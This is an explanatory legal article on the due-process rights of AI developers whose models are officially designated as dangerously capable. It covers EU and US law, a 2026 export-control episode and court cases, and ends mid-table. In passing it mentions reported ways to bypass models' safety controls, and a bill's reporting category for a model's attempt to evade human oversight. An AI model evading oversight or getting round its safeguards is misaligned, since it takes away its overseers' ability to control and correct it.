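# Due-process rights of AI developers facing capability designations

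## Capability designations and the rights a developer can claim

A capability designation is an official finding that an AI model, or the company that developed it, has reached a level of capability or risk that triggers legal duties or exclusions. An agency might find, for example, that a model can discover and exploit software flaws well enough to endanger power grids, or that it can give a novice substantial help toward making a biological weapon. The developer may then have to conduct safety tests and report incidents to the government, may need a license before foreigners can use the model, or may lose public contracts. Due process is the American term for the protections the developer can claim: notice of the finding, access to the evidence, a chance to respond, a statement of reasons, and review by a court. European lawyers call much the same protections the rights of the defense and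 the right to good administration.

Governments often make findings about companies, and the law on how to make them fairly is old. Capability designations strain that law because the evidence can be hard to disclose. An insurer's accounts can usually go into a court file safely, but disclosing a set of prompts that draws working attack code out of a model would endanger people. The test may also be classified or belong to a private firm that sells testing. Capability findings are less certain than they appear, since the capabilities a tester finds depend partly on the tester's effort and skill, and a developer who never sees the test will struggle to show that the tester got it wrong.

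### Three ways a duty attaches

Many duties on advanced AI apply without a designation, because a numerical threshold triggers them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, has a significant effect on the Union market or on society, and can spread at scale through whatever others build on them (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*). Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary additions and multiplications that make up training. No official has to examine the model first, and the provider's own engineers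 can do the count, often before training ends.

A legislature can also leave the classification to the developer. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer determines for itself whether it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whether its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. If both are true, it must publish a safety framework with its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and judge whether each model has reached them. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* counted a similar bill in Illinois, still awaiting signature in June 2026, as the third state law of this kind. Under the California and New York laws, a state official can later sue a developer that breaks its duties, but no official has to find beforehand that a model is dangerous.

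A designation can also come from an official's finding about one developer or one model, and only this kind plainly calls for an individual hearing. A legislature sets a numerical threshold such as 10^25 for everyone as a matter of policy, and whether a company has passed it can be calculated from the company's own records. A developer that classifies itself does not need a hearing because it made the decision itself. But when an agency concludes from tests that a company's model is too capable, the agency has weighed disputed facts about that company, and the company is likely to know things about the model that the agency does not.

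These boundaries are not firm, because compute is only a proxy for ability. A wastefully trained model can exceed the compute threshold without being dangerous, and an efficient one can be dangerous well below it. The AI Act has a correction for each error. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the text of the procedure as amended to July 2026, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative. When the Commission rejects a provider's argument, the provider's duty depends on a judgment about its particular model as well as on the threshold, so the case for a hearing applies again.

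### Who can make such a finding

The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates general-purpose models; national authorities do not. It applies criteria in Annex XIII to the AI Act, including a model's size, training data, results on capability tests and number of business users. In published answers on the Act, the Commission has added that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It can also change the compute threshold without new legislation.

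As of December 2026, no US federal statute gives any agency a general power to designate AI models by capability. In early August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, showed only one enacted federal law on AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers to report on very large training runs, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

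Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, determines whether a model meets that threshold. This is an official finding about a model's ability, but on paper it has no legal consequence. Developers take part voluntarily, by giving the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

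Outsiders also cannot tell which models the order covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that the order does not define "covered frontier model." In August, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the administration had a finished framework but no plan to publish it, so the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which models were in scope. Both were still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed questions that outsiders could not answer.

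Commentators disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework works as licensing in all but name. The best evidence is OpenAI's June 26 statement that it was limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The broad launch followed only after the administration approved it in July. The Center is an advocacy organization, and its claim that OpenAI complied out of fear is an inference from timing, but the request and the approval are facts. Another commentator, writing in Just Security, argued that compulsory licensing would need a statute, that the order invokes none, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it. Both can be right, because a licensing system without legal authority can still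 operate as long as no developer sues.

### The June 2026 export letter

On June 12, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously do without one. The letter covered two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a license before any export, re-export or in-country transfer, including any to a foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users.

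Such letters are fairly routine for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, where they concern particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic says that the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. A hearing is meant to test whether a reply like this is accurate.

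The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology, and that a person who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's replies in bulk. According to the essay, that response is weak because the same regulations do not treat the compiled form of a program as a release of its source code, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

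Commerce ended the episode itself, without a court ruling. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 Commerce lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for a list of named entities, writing that Anthropic's engagement with the government had produced "significant progress". It withdrew the remaining controls four days later, 18 days after its first letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had the effect of a capability designation, but the government imposed them under a power that Congress wrote for another purpose. The lack of a general designation power therefore protects developers less than it seems to.

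### Bills before Congress

Several bills would create a proper designation power, and they differ in how much they leave officials to determine. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, relies mostly on numerical thresholds. It covers training above 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" must also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but never lower them, so it could not use them to cover a small company whose model it found alarming. The bill's emergency power, however, would be a capability designation in the full sense. According to PolicyRisk's summary, Commerce could suspend or limit a single model in response to an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for about 45 days and then for up to 90, with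 renewals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September.

Representative Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), goes further toward making designation a standing system. Commerce would set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation and designate the models and developers that meet them. Designated developers would have seven days to report events such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight or the theft of its weights. The bill provides for notice and an opportunity for a hearing before Commerce imposes a penalty, which can reach $2 million for each day of a violation, but it provides neither for the designation itself. A developer that thought its model did not belong on the list could comment on the draft regulation, but after that it would have to risk a fine to get the hearing the bill guarantees.

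Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed mandatory federal testing for models above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A more recent draft would let the government block models it considers unsafe, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

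Until one of these passes, the only guide to what US courts would require of a capability designation is cases about designations on other grounds. Defense officials can exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk, as they did with Anthropic in 2026, and two courts reached opposite results in that dispute. The Pentagon keeps a list of companies with ties to the Chinese military, and several of them have sued to be removed. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of financial regulators, can place a company other than a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if it finds that the company's distress could threaten the financial system. The insurer MetLife challenged such a finding and got it overturned. None of these is an exact match. Capability designations most resemble the financial cases in their reasoning, since both concern harm that has not happened yet, and the security cases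 in their secrecy.

### Five rights and where they come from

A developer can claim five rights: notice, a hearing, access to the evidence, reasons, and review by a court. In the United States, the first two rest on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to deprive any person, including a company, of life, liberty or property without due process of law. This due process guarantee also governs how much of the evidence the government must show the developer. It applies only where the developer stands to lose a protected interest, meaning liberty or property as courts define those terms. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 supplies most of the rest. Under the Act, a court can set aside agency action that is arbitrary or contrary to law, and it judges the agency on the reasons the agency gave and the documents it had before it, known as the administrative record.

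EU law states these rights more directly than American law does. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles every person to be heard before a Union institution takes an individual measure against them, to see their own file, and to receive reasons. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent tribunal. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the institutions to give reasons for their legal acts, and Article 263 lets the addressee of a decision ask the Union's courts to annul it. A provider before the Commission does not first have to prove that it owns something the US Constitution would protect, an issue that often decides American cases.

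Developers' rights under American law are also limited. Congress exempted export-control decisions under the 2018 statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its judicial review provisions, so Anthropic could not have brought an ordinary challenge to the June letter under that Act. Executive Order 14409 ends with the usual clause that it creates no enforceable rights, but such a clause cannot remove a constitutional right.

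On June 18, four members of Congress sent Commerce questions that suggest how much process was missing that month (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked when anyone in the government had first raised its concerns with the developer, and whether the developer had received the factual basis and an opportunity to fix the problem. They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether Commerce had held other companies' models to the same standard and had followed the interagency process that the statute prescribes for emerging technologies. In July, the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

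### What a designated developer stands to lose

The lightest consequence of designation is more work. A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to do so up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The added work may be modest for a company that already does most of these things, but it may determine whether a small company enters the European market.

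The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Being listed might alarm customers and insurers, or it might serve as advertising, since the list also identifies the most capable models in the world. Under the American framework, by contrast, a secret designation does not publicly damage a developer's reputation, but it also gives the developer nothing to rebut in public, and competitors cannot tell whether officials are treating similar models alike.

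Exclusion does more harm. A supply-chain designation closes off defense contracts and can make other contractors wary of the company's products. The June letter went further by closing off the market itself, under threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties," as quoted by the Miami Herald. A developer earns much of its return on a new model in the months before rivals catch up, so even a short suspension can do harm that a later victory cannot repair. Timing also matters in Europe, where a provider whose model the Commission has designated on its own initiative must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

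## United States: when notice and a hearing are required before a designation

American courts first ask whether the agency made a general rule or a finding about one party, and then whether the finding took away protected liberty or property. If it did, they ask how much process the agency owed and whether it owed that process before the decision took effect. No court has yet applied these steps to a finding about what an AI model can do. The closest decisions come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies. They concern two exiled Iranian groups, a buyer of wind farms and a Chinese maker of laser sensors.

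### A general rule or a finding about one party

The rule for when a hearing is required comes from two tax disputes in Denver. *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), which Open Casebook's *The Structure of Administrative Law* reprints, began when the city paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the land along it. The owners filed written objections within the thirty days the city gave them. The city council then met without telling them, heard nobody and confirmed the charges. The Supreme Court held the assessment void. It said that letting the owners file objections was not enough because a hearing includes the right to support one's case by argument, "however brief," and if need be by proof, "however informal."

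Seven years later, two state boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent, and a property owner objected that it had been given no chance to be heard first. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the complaint. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, giving each of them a direct voice is impracticable, and that their protection lies in their power over those who make the rules. He distinguished *Londoner* as a case about a small number of people whom the city had singled out "upon individual grounds."

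Standard justifications for this line include the political process and the difference between adjudicative facts, which concern a particular party, and legislative facts, which concern the world in general (Zoldan 2023, UC Irvine Law Review). Whether one company's model can walk a novice through culturing a pathogen is plainly an adjudicative fact. The political argument is a little weaker here than it was in Denver, since the largest AI developers have more influence over lawmakers than a landowner on Eighth Avenue did.

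An agency can also write a general rule that in practice applies to only one company. In 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to cap sulfur oxide emissions in Deer Lodge County, Montana, at 7,040 pounds an hour. The county's only significant source was the Anaconda copper company's smelter. It emitted 64,000 pounds an hour, and the company was preparing to cut that to 50,000. Anaconda demanded a trial-type hearing, with subpoenas and cross-examination. The federal appeals court in *Anaconda v. Ruckelshaus* (1973, also in the Open Casebook collection) said the company had no right to one, partly because many other people had a stake in the rule. Anaconda did get a public hearing and another 75 days to submit material.

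An agency could do the same with AI by choosing a threshold that only one existing model exceeds. Under the reasoning in *Anaconda*, the developer could comment on the threshold but could not insist on a trial about it. But if deciding whether the model exceeds the threshold depends on tests and not just on a count of training operations, the agency is deciding on individual grounds, as the Denver council did. By this reasoning, the Commerce Department would need to hold a hearing if it used the emergency power in Representative Obernolte's bill to suspend a single model, however general the thresholds elsewhere in the bill.

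### Stigma-plus

Damage to reputation alone is not a loss of liberty or property, but courts do protect reputation when the government takes away a legal right at the same time, a combination lawyers call stigma-plus.

The doctrine grew out of a Wisconsin law that let a police chief post a notice in a town's liquor stores naming a person as an excessive drinker, without warning that person. For a year, the person could not buy alcohol in the town or receive it as a gift. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a woman named in such a posting should first have had notice and a chance to be heard. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Court found no breach of due process when police distributed a flyer that listed a man among "active shoplifters". The flyer was at least as insulting as the liquor notice, but it did not stop the man from doing anything the law had previously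 allowed.

The D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) states the current test. A company must show harm to its reputation and either formal exclusion or broad preclusion. Formal exclusion means the government has deprived the company of a benefit to which it has a legal right. The usual example in the court's cases is the right to be considered for government contracts on the same terms as everyone else. Broad preclusion means a stigma so severe that it largely shuts the company out of its chosen business.

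Broad preclusion is hard to prove. A dairy company proved it in 1980 because nearly all of its work was for the government and defense officials had found that it "lacked integrity," which would have counted against it in every future bid. The drone maker DJI failed to prove it in the D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) because it still led its market despite losing some large customers. DJI had also forfeited the formal-exclusion argument by not developing it. A large AI developer with millions of paying users would probably fail to prove broad preclusion for the same reason, so it would do better to look for a formal exclusion first. A supply-chain designation like the one defense officials imposed on Anthropic in 2026 is a formal exclusion because it closes off defense contracts.

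### How much process is due, and when

Once a court finds a protected interest, it weighs three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure and the likely value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit separated two questions that the government's lawyers had treated as one: what process the government owes, and when it owes it. The need to keep some information secret affects what an agency must show a company, but it does not by itself explain why the agency cannot show the rest before it decides.

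Suppose an agency tells a developer that its newest model gives novices substantial help toward a biological weapon. The agency proposes to publish that finding and to require a license before anyone abroad can use the model.

The developer's interest is large because it could lose its foreign customers for months, and the finding may also drive away other customers.

The risk of a mistake is also considerable, and the developer is well placed to reduce it. The agency's testers may have used an earlier version of the model, or one without the filters that ordinary users face. They may have counted an answer as dangerous even though any microbiology textbook contains it, or marked a procedure as correct when it would fail in a laboratory. A developer that sees the results can often check for these errors in a few days by running its own tests, so a written exchange would catch many of them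 with little effort. Live witnesses and cross-examination would add less because the dispute is mostly about data and methods, although they might help if the result depended on one expert's judgment of what counts as substantial help.

The government's interest is in preventing mass death, and courts give national security more weight than any other interest an agency can raise. But the relevant harm here is the harm from waiting for the developer's reply. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can restrict dangerous uses while it prepares its reply, and an agency can ask it to. A response period of one or two weeks may then add little risk. If people are already using the model to plan an attack, even a week is too long. The factors therefore favor a short written procedure before the designation, with exceptions for real emergencies, which is close to what the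 D.C. Circuit has required for other security designations.

### The Iranian opposition cases

The line of cases begins with two organizations that opposed the government of Iran, the People's Mojahedin and the National Council of Resistance. In 1999 the Secretary of State designated them together as a foreign terrorist organization. The designation blocked their funds in American banks, barred their representatives and some members from entering the country, and made it a crime to give them material support. The statute did not entitle them to notice, to see the evidence or to reply. They could challenge the designation in court within thirty days, but the court would judge it on a record the Secretary had compiled alone.

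In *National Council*, the D.C. Circuit found that a plausible claim to a small bank account in the United States was enough to establish a protected interest. It then held that, as soon as the Secretary reached a tentative decision, she had to tell the groups that a designation was impending, give them notice of the unclassified material she proposed to rely on, and let them respond at least in writing. She could withhold classified material. The government had argued that the statute already guarded against mistakes because it required the Secretary to consult two other cabinet members and notify Congress. The court replied that notifying other officials did not replace notice to the affected party.

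The judges also allowed the government to give notice after the designation if it shows a court a "particularized need" to do so. The court had accepted such a need in 1988, after the State Department closed a Palestinian information office without a prior hearing. In *National Council*, the Secretary did not try to show one.

Nine years later, the People's Mojahedin was back in court. It had asked the Secretary to revoke its designation, saying that it had renounced violence in 2001 and handed its weapons to American forces in Iraq in 2003. It met State Department officials and submitted evidence. The Secretary refused in January 2009, told the group one day before publishing the refusal, and only then gave it a heavily redacted 20-page summary. The group received more material during the lawsuit, including a report that it had trained women for suicide attacks in Karbala, Iraq. It called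 the report implausible in its last brief, but the judges do not decide whether such reports are true.

In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit sent the State Department's decision back because the group, though free to submit whatever it liked, could not rebut evidence it had never seen. The department argued that it had only 180 days to gather and declassify a record from several agencies, but the court answered that time constraints "cannot override constitutional constraints." Under that reasoning, a short deadline in an AI bill would not by itself excuse an agency from showing a developer the evidence.

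The government also argued that the error was harmless, meaning that it could not have changed the result, because its most important evidence was classified and the group would never have seen it. The court refused to assume this, since a convincing answer to the public evidence might have changed how the Secretary read the classified evidence. It noted that it had once excused a similar failure, in a case where the government had offered a completely new decision and let the groups inspect and add to the record first. An agency that has skipped the notice can therefore still correct the error, but only by deciding again with an open mind.

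### Ralls and the wind farms

In *Ralls*, the court extended the rule from terrorist designations to ordinary business. In March 2012 the Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a US Navy installation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agency heads that screens foreign purchases for security risks, restricted Ralls's access to the sites and stopped further construction. President Obama then ordered the company to sell.

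In *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that due process required the government to inform Ralls of the action, give it access to the unclassified evidence and let it rebut that evidence. Ralls had filed papers, met with officials, given a presentation and answered follow-up questions. The court called this "plainly not enough" because the company had never learned what worried the government and so could not address those concerns in its submissions. The President did not have to reveal any private thinking on security. A fair procedure before CFIUS would have satisfied due process for the President's decision too. An AI statute could likewise have the body that tests a model hear the developer, even if a cabinet secretary signs the designation.

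The courts disagreed about whether Ralls had lost any property. According to Lawfare's summary, the lower court reasoned that Ralls had no protected interest because it had bought the wind farms knowing that a President might veto the deal and had passed up the chance to ask beforehand. The appeals court held that Ralls's rights under state law had fully vested when the purchase closed, even though federal law could later take them away, according to a summary on JD Supra. In *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014), Debevoise noted that most companies notify CFIUS before they close a deal, when their property interests are still contingent, and doubted that the ruling would directly help them.

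Ralls ultimately won procedural relief. *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* reported that, on remand, the trial court ordered CFIUS to hand over the unclassified information and its factual findings, let Ralls rebut them in writing, and then send the President an updated recommendation.

### Hesai v. Department of Defense

The most recent case is also the most useful to an AI developer, because the company had only been put on a list and had not lost property such as a bank account or a wind farm.

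Hesai makes lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances and helps cars drive themselves. Its parent company is based in Shanghai and trades on Nasdaq. A 2021 law requires the Secretary of Defense to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Defense Department may not buy from a listed company, the Department of Homeland Security may not give it contracts, grants or loans, and the Energy Department may not give it various kinds of support. The law has no provision for notifying a company before the Secretary lists it.

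The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025) describes how the department listed Hesai. The department made the decision in November 2023, solely on the ground that Hesai was affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Hesai learned of the decision when the department released the list on January 31, 2024. In March, Hesai sent a detailed letter and a sworn statement from its chief executive, who said the company had never designed its sensors to military specifications. It sent a second letter in April and sued in May.

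Eleven days before the September court argument, the department asked for a postponement, saying it had received new information and expected to make a new decision. On October 15 it took Hesai off the list and immediately put it back on, again without first showing the company the evidence. It now gave four grounds for calling Hesai a contributor to China's merging of military and civilian industry, including help from Chinese government technology programs and advertising on military procurement websites. It also found separately that Hesai contributed to the Chinese defense industrial base.

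The trial judge upheld the new listing in July 2025 without deciding whether Hesai should have had a prior hearing. The judge reasoned that any failure to provide one was harmless because Hesai had already sent its letters, the department had considered them, and the company named no further evidence it would have offered. The judge also thought the dispute was mostly about the meaning of the statute and the strength of the evidence, both of which Hesai could argue in court.

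On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit reversed, holding that Hesai met the stigma-plus test by formal exclusion. The government had not disputed the harm to Hesai's reputation. It argued that the company had lost no right because it could not identify a contract or grant it planned to seek. The court said Hesai did not have to, since nobody in *Constantineau* had asked whether the woman planned to buy alcohol that year. The court left open cases where a company has disavowed all interest in government work, or where the contracts have so little to do with its business that losing them is merely theoretical.

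The court then applied the Iranian cases directly. It concluded that the Secretary should have shown Hesai the unclassified material and given it a meaningful chance to respond before making the listing final, although the statute required neither. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act also has no provision for a hearing before a designation. If a designation under that bill took away a protected interest, the Constitution would still require one.

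The Secretary argued that national security justified acting first. The court repeated that a general appeal to security is not enough and asked for a "particularized" explanation. The Secretary came closest to giving one by arguing that companies with advance notice would spin off assets, hide their owners or conceal information. The judges did not see how that applied to a publicly traded company that was already on the list and knew that the department was watching it. They contrasted its situation with a 1974 case in which officials seized a yacht without warning because the owner could otherwise have sailed it away, destroyed it or hidden it.

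For AI, the closest equivalent to the yacht is downloadable weights. A developer that learned of a coming designation could publish its model's weights the same day, and no later order could recall every copy. An agency with evidence of such a plan, or facing a release date a few days away, would have a much better argument for postponing notice than the Secretary had in *Hesai*. The argument would be weak against a company that had always kept its weights private, and weaker still if the weights had been public for months, because postponing notice would then protect little.

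The appeals court also rejected the harmless-error ruling. It said that when an agency completely fails to follow a required procedure, a court cannot call the failure harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. There was uncertainty here because the grounds had changed. Hesai's spring letters responded to a decision that rested on one ground, and the company could not have tailored them to reasons the department had not yet given. The court sent the matter back for a proper procedure but left the listing in force in the meantime.

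An agency that retests a model after the developer complains would be in the same position. Suppose it first finds that the model can write attack code, receives a rebuttal, and then decides to designate the model for what it can do with pathogens. The earlier rebuttal would not count as a hearing on the new ground, so the agency would have to disclose the new evidence and wait for another reply before designating the model.

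### When a designation only adds duties

Hesai could point to statutes that excluded it from contracts. Many capability designations would only add duties, leaving the developer free to sell to anyone, including the government. It is uncertain whether such a designation takes away anything that the Due Process Clause protects.

A developer's best argument relies on *Constantineau*, which involved a change in legal status unrelated to contracts. The woman in that case could no longer buy liquor "in common with the rest of the citizenry," as the Court put it in *Paul v. Davis*. Similarly, a designated developer that must obtain approval before a release can no longer release models on the same terms as its competitors, which looks like a lost right. A duty to report incidents looks much less like one, because the developer can still do everything it did before and only has to file reports.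 The government would point out that the D.C. Circuit's modern examples of formal exclusion all involve contracts. Still, a license requirement or a ban on release would probably pass the test, while a reporting duty alone probably would not.

Stigma could also be in dispute. The Pentagon never denied that the label "Chinese military company" is damaging, but whether a capability finding is damaging would depend largely on its wording. A finding that a model "provides material assistance with biological weapons and lacks effective safeguards" is an accusation, while "exceeds the threshold for advanced cyber capability" could read almost as praise. Even a secret designation might count as stigma, because the dairy case suggests that a damaging finding shared only among officials can be enough when the company depends on their business.

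A developer can also base a due-process claim on property, which does not depend on reputation. A developer with a model on the market has customer contracts and the income from them. An order that stops those sales resembles the one in *Ralls*, where the rights had already vested. When Anthropic cut off all its users after the June 2026 export letter, it gave up existing business. A developer whose model is still in training is more like a buyer that has not yet closed its deal. It has spent a great deal of money, but it mainly stands to lose future sales. The government might reply that anyone who trains a frontier model today knows that regulation may come. The trial court in *Ralls* accepted a similar argument about known risk, but the appeals court rejected it for vested property.

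A developer would have a harder time basing a claim on compliance costs, because almost every regulation costs someone money. A fine does take property, but an agency could argue that a hearing before the fine is soon enough. The Moran bill promises only that kind of hearing, and the official who holds it might consider only whether the developer failed to report, not whether it belonged on the list. Congress could avoid this problem by writing notice and a right of reply into the statute, since nothing in these cases prevents it from giving developers more protection than the Constitution requires.

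### Developers outside the United States

A foreign developer may have no due process claim. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit rejected a claim by the People's Mojahedin because a foreign entity "without property or presence in this country" has no constitutional rights. Two years later the same group succeeded. The Secretary of State had declared it and the National Council to be one organization, and the Council had an office in the National Press Building in Washington and claimed a bank account. The D.C. Circuit therefore held that the Council's presence was also the Mojahedin's. It did not say how substantial a foreign organization's connections to the United States must be.

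Hesai could claim due-process protection because one of the two companies that sued was incorporated in California, with offices in Palo Alto and Detroit. An AI company in Hangzhou or Paris that has an American subsidiary, staff and customer contracts should be able to claim the same protection. A laboratory that only posts its weights online for anyone to download, and has no office, account or customers in the United States, probably cannot, even if thousands of Americans use its model. A laboratory that is an arm of a foreign government might fail for another reason, since the court treated dealings between governments as diplomacy, outside the Due Process Clause.

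### What a notice letter should contain

The D.C. Circuit sketched a two-sentence sample notice in *National Council*. It begins "We are considering designating you", states that the Secretary will use classified information as well as a summarized record, and invites the organization to present evidence. A letter about an AI model also needs to explain how the agency reached its finding, because the developer cannot test the finding otherwise. The items below combine what the court has required with what a developer would need to use its rights.

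1. The proposed action, the law that authorizes it, and a plain statement that the decision is still tentative. *National Council* requires notice of the action as soon as the agency has reached a tentative decision.

2. The exact model: its version, whether the testers had switched off its safeguards, and what tools they gave it. No court has ruled on this, but a developer that cannot tell which system failed the test cannot tailor its reply, and the lack of a chance to do so was the fault in *Ralls*.

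3. The part of the legal definition that each finding is meant to satisfy. In *People's Mojahedin* the D.C. Circuit told the Secretary to supply this, after it could not tell whether an allegation of fraudulent fundraising was meant to show terrorist activity, the capability for it or the intent.

4. The unclassified evidence itself, such as test reports, scores and expert assessments. A description is not enough, since *Ralls* requires access.

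5. The sources that the agency believes. The record in *People's Mojahedin* contained reports that cast doubt on their own accuracy, and the Secretary had not said which of them she accepted. An agency with three evaluations that disagree should say which one it relies on.

6. A statement that the agency is also relying on classified material, if it is. The agency need not disclose the contents. If it is holding back unclassified test material because the material is dangerous, it should say so separately and give the reason, because the cases that excuse nondisclosure concern classified information.

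7. The consequences of the designation and the date on which they would begin, so that the developer can warn customers or propose a milder measure.

8. How to respond, to whom and by when. The court has required an opportunity to respond in writing and has said that nothing close to a trial is necessary. It has set no minimum number of days. A fair period would at least let the developer repeat the tests that the agency relies on.

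9. A commitment to consider the reply before deciding, and to send a new letter if the grounds or the evidence change. The relisting of Hesai shows why the second half of that commitment is needed.

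## Two US designations of Anthropic and their opposite results in court

Anthropic received no notice letter of this kind before the Defense Department shut the company out of its supply chain in March 2026. The two lawsuits that followed are the fullest test so far of an AI developer's procedural rights in American courts. They concerned supply-chain risk and contract terms. The government worried that Anthropic's Claude models might not do what the military wanted, and nobody claimed that they had crossed a capability threshold. But the judges had to decide whether officials may act against a developer first and hear its side afterward, and a capability designation would raise the same issue.

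The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, acted under two statutes at once, and challenges to the two actions went to different courts. A federal trial judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in September.

### From the ultimatum to the refusal

The dispute began as a contract negotiation, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance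 of Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders and gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if they refused, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

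The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted an order to designate the company. His post also forbade anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, and it ended, "This decision is final." Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, then wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, the next business day. Hegseth made the formal determination under both statutes on March 3.

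Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here." The letter under the older statute gave Anthropic thirty days to appeal, but the company did not yet have Michael's memo. It sued in both courts on March 9. The department sent the supporting material on March 19 and refused to reconsider on June 3.

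On March 26 Judge Lin temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the older statute. In April, however, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the newer statute, so the exclusion stayed in force while Anthropic challenged it.

### What the two statutes require

The older statute, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010 and is part of defense procurement law. Congress enacted section 4713 of Title 41 in the *SECURE Technology Act* (2018), and any executive agency can use it.

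| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that an agency or its contractors use |
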